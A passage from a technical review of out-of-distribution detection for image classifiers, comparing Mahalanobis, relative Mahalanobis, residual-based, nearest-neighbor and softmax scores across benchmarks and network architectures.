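| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5% | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.8% | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.1% |

Spectral normalization made a large difference to the density score in only one of these rows, CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet on the Wide-ResNet, where the score did worse than softmax entropy without it and better with it. In the other Wide-ResNet rows, the density score already beat softmax entropy without spectral normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections alone may keep the features sensitive to the input. The VGG-16 results fit this explanation, because VGG-16 has no residual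 connections, and without them spectral normalization limits how much distances can grow but not how much they can shrink. But VGG-16 is also a less accurate classifier, so comparing the architectures doesn't isolate the effect of residual connections.

Part of the benefit of spectral normalization is unrelated to feature distances. For detecting SVHN images with a model trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC of softmax entropy from 77.4% to 85.4% and left the density score unchanged. Hard cases remain difficult even with this constraint. On ImageNet-O, a set of images collected because they fool ImageNet classifiers, DDU with a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of only 59.4%, compared with 50.7% for softmax entropy.

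More recent work questions whether retraining is necessary. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a layer in an ordinary network that had not collapsed. They counted a layer as collapsed if the variance within classes was less than 20% of the total variance. In a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse to the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some layers just before the collapse still allowed accurate classification by the nearest class mean. Jimenez and Katzfuss fitted their Gaussians to features from such a layer.

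They tested this on networks trained on digits, some of them ambiguous, with Fashion-MNIST as OOD data. A ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 99% whether it was used in its ordinary form, with spectral normalization or with the intermediate layer, so this test was too easy to show a difference. For VGG-16, the intermediate layer raised the AUROC from 93% to 100%. This is better evidence because it shows that the network still held the information before the penultimate layer. It also weakens an illustration by Mukhoti and colleagues, who compared a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization to VGG-16 on the same data and so changed both the architecture and the constraint. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) also reports avoiding collapse with a looser constraint and without requiring residual layers.

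Researchers also disagree about whether features should stay spread out at all. The lower bound keeps images of the same class apart, whereas *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that compact, well-separated classes generally improve detection by reducing overlap with OOD features. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that adding a loss that pulls each class's features together lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is weak evidence of harm because it compares single training runs, and five runs with the added loss had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Ray also trained the detector's final scoring step on images from SVHN, one of the OOD test sets.

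### Separating collapse from a poor score

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input for two reasons. The input's feature vector may resemble that of an in-distribution input, in which case no score computed from the vector can help, or the vector may differ in ways to which the distance gives too little weight. Pearce and colleagues' estimate of overlap did not separate these two causes.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to tell ID from OOD feature vectors, and tested it on new ones. They did this for each combination of four ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets. Unlike a real detector, the oracle learns from examples of the OOD data. They treated the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect AUROC as error that no detection score computed from those features can avoid. This gap was substantial on the difficult datasets.

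They then applied the Mahalanobis score to a reduced set of directions, found by principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together, using whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) worked best. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, and for the two Vision Transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. In these networks, the original score left much of the information in the features unused. However, a deployed detector could not choose the directions this way. The 32 directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on the others.

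The oracle measures collapse only approximately. A linear classifier can miss a curved boundary, which would overstate the unavoidable error. It can also pick up differences in how the datasets' images were photographed or compressed, which would understate how much the objects themselves overlap.

A more direct test would count individual misses. It would train a flexible classifier on ID and OOD features, then set both the classifier and the distance score to accept 95% of the same held-out ID images. If the distance score accepted 400 of 1,000 OOD images and the classifier also accepted 150 of those 400, collapse would account for about 150 misses and the score for the other 250. Repeating the count at earlier layers would show where the network discards the information. Repeating it with and without spectral normalization would show which group of misses the constraint reduces. If it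 mainly reduced the 250, its benefit would come from features that suit the Gaussian score better, not from preventing collapse.

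## Which directions in feature space carry the signal: raw and relative Mahalanobis distance

Li and colleagues found that the directions most useful for detection can change with the OOD dataset. The Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per direction, so it is easy to study this by dropping some terms and seeing how detection changes.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which directions in feature space carry the signal. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), Kamoi and Kobayashi found it in directions along which the training data vary little. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues found it in the directions of largest variance and treated the rest as noise.

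### The case for low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the Mahalanobis score works even though a tied covariance describes a classifier's features poorly. They hypothesized that a few directions hold almost all the variance and the class information, while the many remaining directions, which the classifier barely uses, reveal unfamiliar inputs.

To test it, they defined the partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums over a chosen set S of directions:

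PMD_S(z) = Σ_(i in S) (u_i · (z − μ_c))² / λ_i

Here u_i is the i-th direction, λ_i is the variance along it, and the directions run from the largest variance to the smallest. They also defined the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the classes and measures the distance to one Gaussian with the mean μ_0 and covariance C_0 of all training features:

MD_0(z) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ C_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

The table shows the AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data:

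| Distance | Directions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest class | All 512 | 93.92% |
| To the nearest class | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| To the nearest class | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Marginal | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Marginal | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean, to the mean | All 512 | 89.33% |

Leaving out the nine directions of largest variance did not reduce detection performance, but it did reduce classification accuracy. A linear classifier reached 94.1% accuracy on all 512 directions, 94.1% on those nine alone and 20.5% on the other 503, where chance is 10%.

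The means of ten classes can differ from their overall mean in at most nine directions, so nine is a natural place for the cut, although Kamoi and Kobayashi call it arbitrary. The classification test found its directions without first subtracting the class means, so it corresponds to the marginal distance in the table, not the class-wise one. The most direct evidence for the hypothesis is therefore the 93.94% AUROC of the marginal distance on directions 10 to 512, which are almost useless for classification. The first nine directions alone reached 88.09%, so they also carry some signal.

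If Mahalanobis and softmax scores use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added the tuned softmax score of Liang and colleagues to the marginal distance, using several layers and slightly perturbed inputs as Lee and colleagues had. They tuned the detectors on SVHN and tested them on Tiny-ImageNet. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 68.2% for the softmax score, 74.1% for the marginal distance and 86.3% for both together. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding the softmax score lowered the AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%. The combination helped in most of their other cases, but a poor score can make the combined detector worse.

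### The case for high-variance directions

Ren and colleagues tested a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data. In the 120 directions of largest variance, OOD inputs had clearly larger average distances than ID inputs. In the remaining directions, the averages were about the same. The Mahalanobis distance over all directions had an AUROC of only 74.98%.

They also ordered the directions by variance and computed partial distances for every possible cutoff. As they added directions, starting with the largest variance, the AUROC rose to a peak of 79.72% with 76 directions and then fell. When they instead removed the high-variance directions first, the AUROC dropped. The marginal distance, which had matched the class-wise distance on SVHN, was close to chance here at 52.88%.

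Directions without signal can hurt detection because each one adds random variation to the sum. Suppose ID and OOD inputs have the same distribution in 512 directions. Under the Gaussian model, the sum over those directions has a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. Now add one direction in which OOD inputs are centered four standard deviations from the nearest class mean. This raises their average sum by 4² = 16, which is half the standard deviation of the noise. The AUROC of the total is about 64%, although that one direction would give 99.5% by itself.

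The simulation of Ren and colleagues has the same structure. It has two classes and 1,024 features, each with standard deviation 0.25. The class means are −1 and 1 in the first feature and 0 in all others. The OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3 in the first feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class. This shift adds 64 to the average distance, while noise gives the distance a standard deviation of about 45. The AUROC expected from these numbers is about 83%, and the measured value was 83.13%.

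The effect depends on how many directions lack a signal, not on their variance. Dividing by the variance puts all directions on the same scale, so directions without a signal add the same amount of noise whether their variance is high or low.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Dropping the useless directions requires knowing which they are, and the best cut depends on the OOD data. Ren and colleagues instead subtract the marginal distance from the distance to each class:

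RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)

The relative Mahalanobis score (RMD) is the smallest of these differences across the classes, and a large value indicates an unfamiliar input. It has no settings to tune.

The difference is a likelihood ratio in disguise. Let p_k be the Gaussian density of class k, with the tied covariance C, and p_0 the density of the single Gaussian for all training data. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, minus half the logarithm of the covariance's determinant, minus a constant. Subtracting the two logarithms gives

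log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = −½ RMD_k(z) + ½ log(det C_0 / det C)

The last term is the same for every class and every input, so ranking inputs by RMD is the same as ranking them by the largest ratio p_k/p_0. The ideal detector would use the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density, so RMD treats the broad Gaussian p_0 as a stand-in for the unknown OOD density. That is plausible for new classes from the same pool of photographs, whose features probably land in the general region of the training features, but much less plausible for house numbers or noise.

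One can also work out exactly which directions RMD ignores. The covariance of all training data is C_0 = C + B, where B is the covariance of the class means, weighted by class size. With a suitable choice of coordinates, C and B have no correlations between directions and every within-class variance is 1. If the overall mean is at zero, one direction contributes

(z − m_k)² − z² / (1 + b)

to RMD_k, where m_k is the mean of class k in that direction and b is the variance of the class means. If all class means coincide there, b and every m_k are zero, and the contribution is z² − z² = 0 no matter how extreme z is. The means of K classes differ in at most K − 1 directions, so RMD depends on at most 9 combinations of features for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

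In the simulation, the overall variance of the first feature is 17 times the within-class variance. An OOD input whose first feature is 3 lies eight within-class standard deviations from the nearest class mean and twelve from the overall mean, so its RMD is 64 − 144/17 = 55.5. An ID input at its class mean has an RMD of −0.9. The other 1,023 features cancel almost completely in the subtraction, and the AUROC was 100%. The AUROC was also 100% when Ren and colleagues used features from a small trained network instead of the raw inputs.

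The cancellation also makes RMD miss some differences that the raw Mahalanobis score can detect. In the cat, dog and horse example, the feature vectors (2, 1, 50) and (2, 1, 0) have identical logits, but the raw score can separate them. RMD gives them the same score if the class means agree on the third feature and that feature is uncorrelated with the other two.

This makes RMD more similar to softmax than to the raw distance, because the gaps between the logits of the fitted Gaussian classifier depend on the same K − 1 combinations of features. However, RMD can keep growing as an input moves away from all classes within those directions, while softmax confidence would tend to 1.

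Ren and colleagues tested the score on networks that they trained from scratch. The genomics task is to recognize bacteria from DNA sequences of 250 letters, with 10 bacteria classes as ID data and 60 others as OOD data. The AUROC was:

| ID data | OOD data | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
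| Genomics | Genomics, other bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) beat the Mahalanobis score (MD) by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 16 on genomics. RMD beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by less than 1 point on both image tasks and by 2.5 points on genomics. For these networks, MD had done worse than the classifier's own confidence, and RMD mostly corrected that. In the separate analysis of directions, subtracting the marginal distance raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

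Dividing by a background density also helped when Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a density by transforming a simple distribution step by step. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 76.10% to 78.34%. The more flexible model still did worse than the Gaussian version of RMD, so the benefit seems to come from dividing by the background density and not from a better fit.

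### How training changes the raw distance

The raw Mahalanobis score was unstable during training in the genomics experiment. Its AUROC was 66.19% after 50,000 steps, when the network's accuracy was 88.59% on training data and 82.20% on test data. After 500,000 steps, those accuracies had risen to 99.96% and 85.71%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. The AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) increased along with accuracy and then leveled off.

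Test accuracy was still improving while the detector got worse, so choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy would have given a bad one for the raw Mahalanobis score. Finding the better checkpoint would require OOD data.

Overfitting may be the cause. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly can give training inputs more compact features than new inputs from the same classes. The fitted covariance is then too small for new ID inputs, which increases their distances. RMD would be less sensitive to this because the increase affects both of its terms in the directions the classes share. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation. Fitting the covariance on held-out ID data at several points during training could test it.

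### The useful part of the spectrum differs between networks

The two analyses used different networks and different data, so their disagreement could come from either. Janiak and colleagues compared many networks on the same ID data, ImageNet-1k. For each direction i they measured the separation

S_i = (average squared OOD deviation − average squared ID deviation) / λ_i

A positive value means that OOD inputs contribute more to the Mahalanobis distance than ID inputs do. FPR95 was then recomputed using only the highest-variance directions or only the lowest-variance ones.

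The directions that carry the signal vary by network, so neither side of the dispute is right about all networks. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, achieved its best FPR95 mainly with the low-variance directions.

A large separation S_i did not guarantee good detection either. One version of BEiTv2, another transformer, had stronger separation in many directions than a version with different fine-tuning, but its FPR95 was no better and sometimes worse. This is partly because, as in the example of the 512 noisy directions, detection depends on how much the total distance varies between inputs, while S_i compares only averages.

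Recent evidence from medical images favors the low-variance directions. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a feature vector and then reconstructs it, on ID features. It then applies a marginal Mahalanobis distance to the residual, the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. On tissue images of dividing and non-dividing cells, over 90% of the residual variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. For far-OOD images of breast cells from a different kind of examination, the ratio of OOD to ID deviation was 1.64 times larger in the remaining low-variance directions.

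Their detection results, however, extend to harder cases such as near-OOD tissue images from other cancer types and species. On these images, weighting the residual by its inverse variance gave an AUROC of 83.43%, compared with 77.80% for its unweighted length and 48.93%, about chance, for MSP. The ID data have only two classes, so the class means differ in a single direction, and a score restricted to that direction has little information for detecting OOD inputs.

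### Scores that use the residual directions

Several detectors split feature space into a principal part, where training features mostly lie, and a residual part, where they vary little. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, fit a flat subspace to the training features, with enough dimensions to capture a set share of the variance. They score an input by the Euclidean distance from its feature vector to this subspace. They also define a Mahalanobis distance within the subspace, which corresponds to the high-variance partial distance. The distance to the subspace weights all residual directions equally, so it avoids dividing by tiny variances but cannot emphasize the directions in which training features vary least.

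Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the residual with the logits. They argue that each misses something, since logits discard many directions and the residual contains no information about which class an input resembles. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) computes its score as follows:

1. It moves the origin of feature space to a point where the logits need no offsets.
2. It finds the D directions along which the training features extend furthest from this origin, and computes the length R(z) of the part of z outside them.
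3. It multiplies R(z) by a constant α, the average top logit on training images divided by the average residual length. The result is a "virtual logit" for an extra class.
4. It applies softmax to all the logits and uses the probability of the extra class as the OOD score.

Suppose the average top logit on the training data is 4 and the average residual length is 0.5, so α = 8. An input with logits 4, 2 and 1 and a residual length of 0.5 has a virtual logit of 4 and an OOD score of 46%. If its residual length is 1 instead, the virtual logit is 8 and the score is 98%. Softmax on the original three logits would give "cat" a probability of 84% in both cases.

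Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by

α R(z) + E(x)

where E is the energy. ViM is therefore the energy score plus a penalty for leaving the principal directions. With a BiT network, a large residual network trained on ImageNet-1k, its average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 90.91%, and the best competing score reached 86.62%. The residual alone did comparatively badly on the iNaturalist plants, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the need to distinguish similar classes.

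The choice of dimension D determines which directions count as residual. Bitterwolf and colleagues follow the original recommendation, which sets D to 1,000 for networks with 2,048 or more features, 512 for those with 768 to 2,047, and half the number of features for smaller networks. That leaves 1,048 of 2,048 directions as residual in a ResNet-50 and 256 of 768 in a standard Vision Transformer, or about half of the first feature space and a third of the second.

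*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the covariance matrix separately for each input. The method L2-normalizes all features, takes the part z_r of the input's feature vector that lies in the residual directions, and subtracts z_r z_rᵀ from the tied covariance C before inverting it. This is meant to undo the stretching that unusual training images cause. Reducing the variance along the input's own residual should increase its distance.

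For large residuals, the calibration reduces the squared distance instead of increasing it as intended. Let p = z_rᵀ C⁻¹ z_r be the residual's squared Mahalanobis length, and suppose that the class means have no residual part and that the residual and principal directions are uncorrelated. The residual adds p to the squared distance before the calibration and p/(1 − p) after it. This is an increase if p is below 1. If p is above 1, the new matrix has a negative variance in the residual's direction, and the contribution becomes negative. It is −1.04 for p = 25 and −1.01 for p = 100.

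Guo and colleagues report that p is far above 1 in their ImageNet experiments, and their proof that the total distance stays positive depends on this. Under the assumptions above, the calibrated score is therefore nearly the same as the distance in the principal directions alone. This makes it consistent with Ren and colleagues' approach, although it was motivated by the idea that OOD inputs stand out in the residual directions.

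Its results fit this reading. On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as ID data, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 51.8% for the calibrated score, 60.4% for a Mahalanobis score on normalized features and 65.9% for ViM, which rewards large residuals. On a Vision Transformer, the averages were 26.9% for the calibrated score, 27.1% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score and 27.3% for ViM. Removing the residual's contribution seems to have helped the ResNet-50 and made little difference to the Vision Transformer.

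### Does near-OOD against far-OOD explain the disagreement?

The results probably differ because Kamoi and Kobayashi computed their partial distances on far-OOD data and Ren and colleagues on near-OOD data. Low-variance directions may record properties that all training images share, such as the camera, the resolution or the kind of scene. House numbers lack these properties, so they stand out in those directions. CIFAR-10 images share these properties with CIFAR-100, so only the directions that separate classes can reveal them as unfamiliar. The marginal distance's AUROC supports this explanation, since it was 93.92% on the far-OOD data and 52.88% on the near-OOD data.

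But the two networks also learned different numbers of classes, ten in the first case and a hundred in the second. When Ren and colleagues reversed their pair and used CIFAR-10 as ID data, the OOD data were still near, but the marginal distance reached 83.81% and RMD improved on the raw score by only 1.2 points. When a network has learned only ten classes, more of the difference between those classes and new ones may lie in directions that don't separate the ten.

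The ImageNet results of Janiak and colleagues don't follow the near-far division either. If that division explained the disagreement, RMD should help on near-OOD data and hurt on far-OOD data. On the near-OOD datasets, RMD had a lower FPR95 than the raw score for 17 of their 22 networks on NINCO but for only 5 on SSB-hard. The SSB-hard result deserves little weight because so many of that dataset's images are really ID. On the far-OOD datasets, RMD helped about as often as it hurt. It did better for 12 networks on Textures and for 11 on iNaturalist, with two ties. Its effect on each dataset varied with the network.

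On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 768 features, the class means can differ in every direction, so no direction cancels exactly. RMD multiplies the weight of z² in each direction by b/(1 + b), where b is the ratio of the variance of the class means to the within-class variance. It keeps about 1% of the weight where b is 0.01 and 80% where b is 4. How much RMD discards therefore depends on how the network spreads the class means across feature space.

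A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. It would hold out ten of CIFAR-100's classes as near-OOD data and use SVHN as far-OOD data. It would then train the same architecture on 10, 30 or 90 of the remaining classes, several times each, and compute RMD and the partial distances for every cut through the spectrum. If the near-far division matters, high-variance directions should work better on the held-out classes and low-variance directions on SVHN, in all the networks. If the number of classes matters, the best cut should move as that number grows. Repeating the experiment with a second architecture would show how much the results depend on the network.

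Another test would change the style of images but not their classes, for example by blurring both the ID test images and the images of held-out classes. Results from Di Salvo and colleagues hint at the outcome. Their detector had an AUROC of 93.43% on tissue images of the same kind from a different scanner, ten points higher than on the near-OOD images. The neighbor score showed the same gap, so it is not specific to inverse-variance weighting. If low-variance directions flag a blurred image of a familiar class as readily as a sharp image of a new class, their signal is partly a response to style. Whether flagging a blurred dog counts as success depends on the application, because the dog is still ID under the class-based definition.

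## Confidence, Gaussian and neighbor scores compared on the same models

A better network can improve every score, so a fair comparison requires computing all the scores from the same trained network. Unless noted otherwise, the networks below were trained as classifiers with the standard cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class.

### Two convolutional networks in 2022

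*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* compared the scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Two of its OOD datasets, LSUN and iSUN, contain photographs of scenes. The FPR95, in percent, was:

| Score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.66 | 45.21 | 54.57 | 66.45 | 62.46 | 57.67 |
| Energy | 54.41 | 10.19 | 27.52 | 55.23 | 42.77 | 38.02 |
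| Mahalanobis | 9.24 | 67.73 | 6.02 | 23.21 | 83.50 | 37.94 |
| k-th neighbor | 27.97 | 18.50 | 24.68 | 26.74 | 47.84 | 29.15 |

The neighbor score had the lowest average, although it came second on all five datasets, behind Mahalanobis on SVHN, iSUN and Textures and behind energy on LSUN and Places. Mahalanobis and energy had almost the same average, but Mahalanobis ranged from 6% to 84%. The average therefore depends heavily on which datasets are included. On SVHN, iSUN and Textures alone, Mahalanobis would average 12.8% and the neighbor score 26.5%.

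Mahalanobis accepted 68% of the LSUN scenes but only 6% of the iSUN scenes, so scene content doesn't explain its results. The LSUN images here are crops, whereas the iSUN images are whole photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny-ImageNet from their benchmark because those images contain obvious artifacts. Mahalanobis may be detecting similar traces of resizing in iSUN.

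Sun and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. SUN is another collection of scenes. The first five columns give FPR95 and the last gives AUROC, all in percent:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.99 | 70.83 | 73.99 | 68.00 | 66.95 | 81.99 |
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
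| Mahalanobis | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 55.80 | 87.43 | 55.47 |
| k-th neighbor | 59.77 | 68.88 | 78.15 | 10.90 | 54.68 | 84.37 |

The neighbor score had a better average FPR95 than energy but a worse average AUROC. Its lead on FPR95 came entirely from Textures. On the other three datasets, which contain plants and scenes, its FPR95 averaged 68.9%, worse than both energy (60.0%) and the simplest baseline, MSP (66.6%). The Mahalanobis score was close to chance overall. Its AUROC on SUN and Places was about 42%, so it usually scored scenes as more familiar than ImageNet images.

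Even the Textures result is less impressive than it looks. If about a quarter of the dataset is really ID, as the sample of Bitterwolf and colleagues suggests, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would accept about 24% of the dataset. The neighbor score accepted only 10.9% of the dataset, so it would have rejected at least 57% of those ID images. It was probably responding in part to the look of a close-up pattern, not only to the absence of a known object.

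### Twelve transformers in 2026

The table in which Janiak and colleagues compare detectors covers twelve transformers whose last training stage used ImageNet-1k labels. It averages FPR95 over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a set of varied photographs. The second column below averages the results of the same twelve networks on NINCO alone, which is near-OOD and has the cleanest labels:

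| Score | Five OOD datasets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Maximum logit | 53.0% | 68.1% |
| k-th neighbor | 40.1% | 47.0% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 51.9% |
| Mahalanobis (MD) | 37.2% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (RMD) | 37.2% | 40.8% |

MD beat both output scores, MSP and the maximum logit, on all twelve networks when results were averaged over the five datasets. The neighbor score beat MSP on all twelve and the maximum logit on ten, but beat MD on only three. ViM, which adds an energy term to a distance, lost most of its advantage on NINCO, where the maximum logit was also weak.

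These averages can't be compared directly with those of 2022, because the networks and the OOD datasets differ. However, both sets of experiments include iNaturalist and Textures, and iNaturalist was harder than Textures on the ResNet-50 but easier on the transformers. MD accepted 97% of the iNaturalist plants and 56% of Textures on the ResNet-50, but an average of 11% and 36% on the twelve transformers. The neighbor score shows the same reversal within the 2022 experiments, which used the same OOD images for the ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer. Its FPR95 was 59.8% on iNaturalist and 10.9% on Textures with the ResNet-50, compared with 7.3% and 39.9% with the ViT-B/16.

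Pretraining on a larger dataset may be one reason, since such datasets contain many more plants. It can't be the only reason, because Janiak and colleagues found that MD also accepted fewer plants (20.6%) than textures (37.6%) with a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

The two papers report opposite rankings of MD and the neighbor score on a ViT-B/16. Sun and colleagues found that the neighbor score beat MD on all four of their OOD datasets. On Textures, its FPR95 was 39.9%, against 70.5% for MD. In the 2026 comparison, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an average FPR95 of 35.7% with MD and 47.7% with the neighbor score. With MD, its FPR95 on Textures was 31.9%. The networks come from different training runs and the detectors from different code, so the architecture alone is not enough to predict the ranking.

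### Rankings that change with the dataset

The 2023 results of Zhang and colleagues cover both kinds of OOD data for convolutional networks. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k. The AUROC, in percent, was:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1k, near | ImageNet-1k, far |
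|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| MD | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| RMD | 89.8 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 78.7 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| k-th neighbor | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

On far-OOD data, the neighbor score and ViM beat MSP and energy on all three benchmarks. On near-OOD data, the neighbor score was the best of the six on CIFAR-10 but almost 5 points behind MSP and energy on ImageNet-1k. RMD was the only distance score that kept up with MSP and energy on near-OOD data across all three benchmarks. The far-OOD comparison on ImageNet is slightly circular because difficulty determined which datasets counted as far-OOD.

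None of the six was the best overall on ImageNet-1k. ASH and ReAct, which alter the activations before scoring, reached 95.7% and 93.7% on far-OOD data and 78.2% and 77.4% on near-OOD data. But ASH fell to 75.3% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. The near-OOD AUROC of the raw Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three training runs, compared with 0.2 for the neighbor score, so testing the Mahalanobis score on one network can be misleading.

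Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers. But in their benchmark, which tests every method under the same protocol, the ranking still changes from one dataset to the next.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, formed 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and tuned nothing on OOD data. They compared MSP, MD and ODIN (the softmax score of Liang and colleagues), running ODIN with a temperature of 1,000 and no change to the input. MD had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and than ODIN on 12.

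However, most of these pairs are far-OOD, which probably helped MD. Six of them use house numbers as the ID data and photographs of objects, faces or scenes as the OOD data. Six of the 16 pairs use the resized Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues later rejected. The count of wins also doesn't measure how large they were.

When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only 10% of the ID data, MD beat MSP on 7 pairs instead of 14 and ODIN on 3 instead of 12. Their results suggest that the covariance estimate, to which they attribute the drop, is not the main reason. They also tested a distance that needs no covariance, the average squared Euclidean distance to 20 training images of the closest class, and its wins over ODIN fell from 12 pairs to 3 as well. Training on less data gives a worse network, whose features may be less useful for any distance.

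They also built two toy datasets with two features each, on which a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbor classifier both classify every ID test point correctly. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. MSP is more confident on every OOD point than on any ID point, so its AUROC is 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the class boundary, with a few stray ID points near them. MSP has an AUROC of 100% and the distance 32.5%. The distance scores this low because it uses only the single nearest training point, and a larger k would probably help. Even so, MSP is better suited to ambiguous inputs between two classes, and a distance to inputs far from the training data.

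### Recent comparisons in which output scores win

The twelve-network table of Janiak and colleagues omits some cases unfavorable to distance scores. In their longer list of 21 networks, the maximum logit beat MD on five. Four of these had no final training stage on ImageNet-1k labels. The fifth, a small Vision Transformer, had one, and its average FPR95 was 44.4% with the maximum logit, 51.0% with MD and 53.8% with the neighbor score. Much of MD's error came from Textures, where it accepted 70% of the images as familiar.

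The maximum logit had its best result on a BEiTv2 transformer fine-tuned on the labels of the larger ImageNet-22k, with an FPR95 of 25.8% compared with 43.6% for MD and 29.5% for ViM. This comparison may be unfair to the distances, because the OOD images in SSB-hard come from categories of ImageNet-21k, essentially the same larger collection. The network had probably learned many of the "unknown" classes from their labels, and the logits would naturally reflect that.

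Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four (frog, horse, ship and truck) as unknown. They trained only a linear classifier, with cross-entropy, on top of pretrained networks that they left unchanged. The third network, CLIP, had learned to match images with captions. The AUROC was:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
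|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
| Average distance to 5 neighbors | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

On the two convolutional networks, both distances performed close to chance and the energy score did best. On CLIP, the two distances and energy had nearly the same AUROC, but at the threshold that detected 95% of the unknown images, energy wrongly flagged 37.6% of the known images, compared with 51.8% for the Mahalanobis score.

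This is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers because it rests on one split of one small dataset, and nothing in the training moved the features of the six known classes closer together. The paper's formula for energy also has its sign reversed, but the code probably used the usual sign, since the AUROCs are well above 50%. A stronger example is the ConvNeXtV2-B result in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, where energy had the lower FPR95 and the neighbor score had the higher AUROC.

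### Explanations and tests

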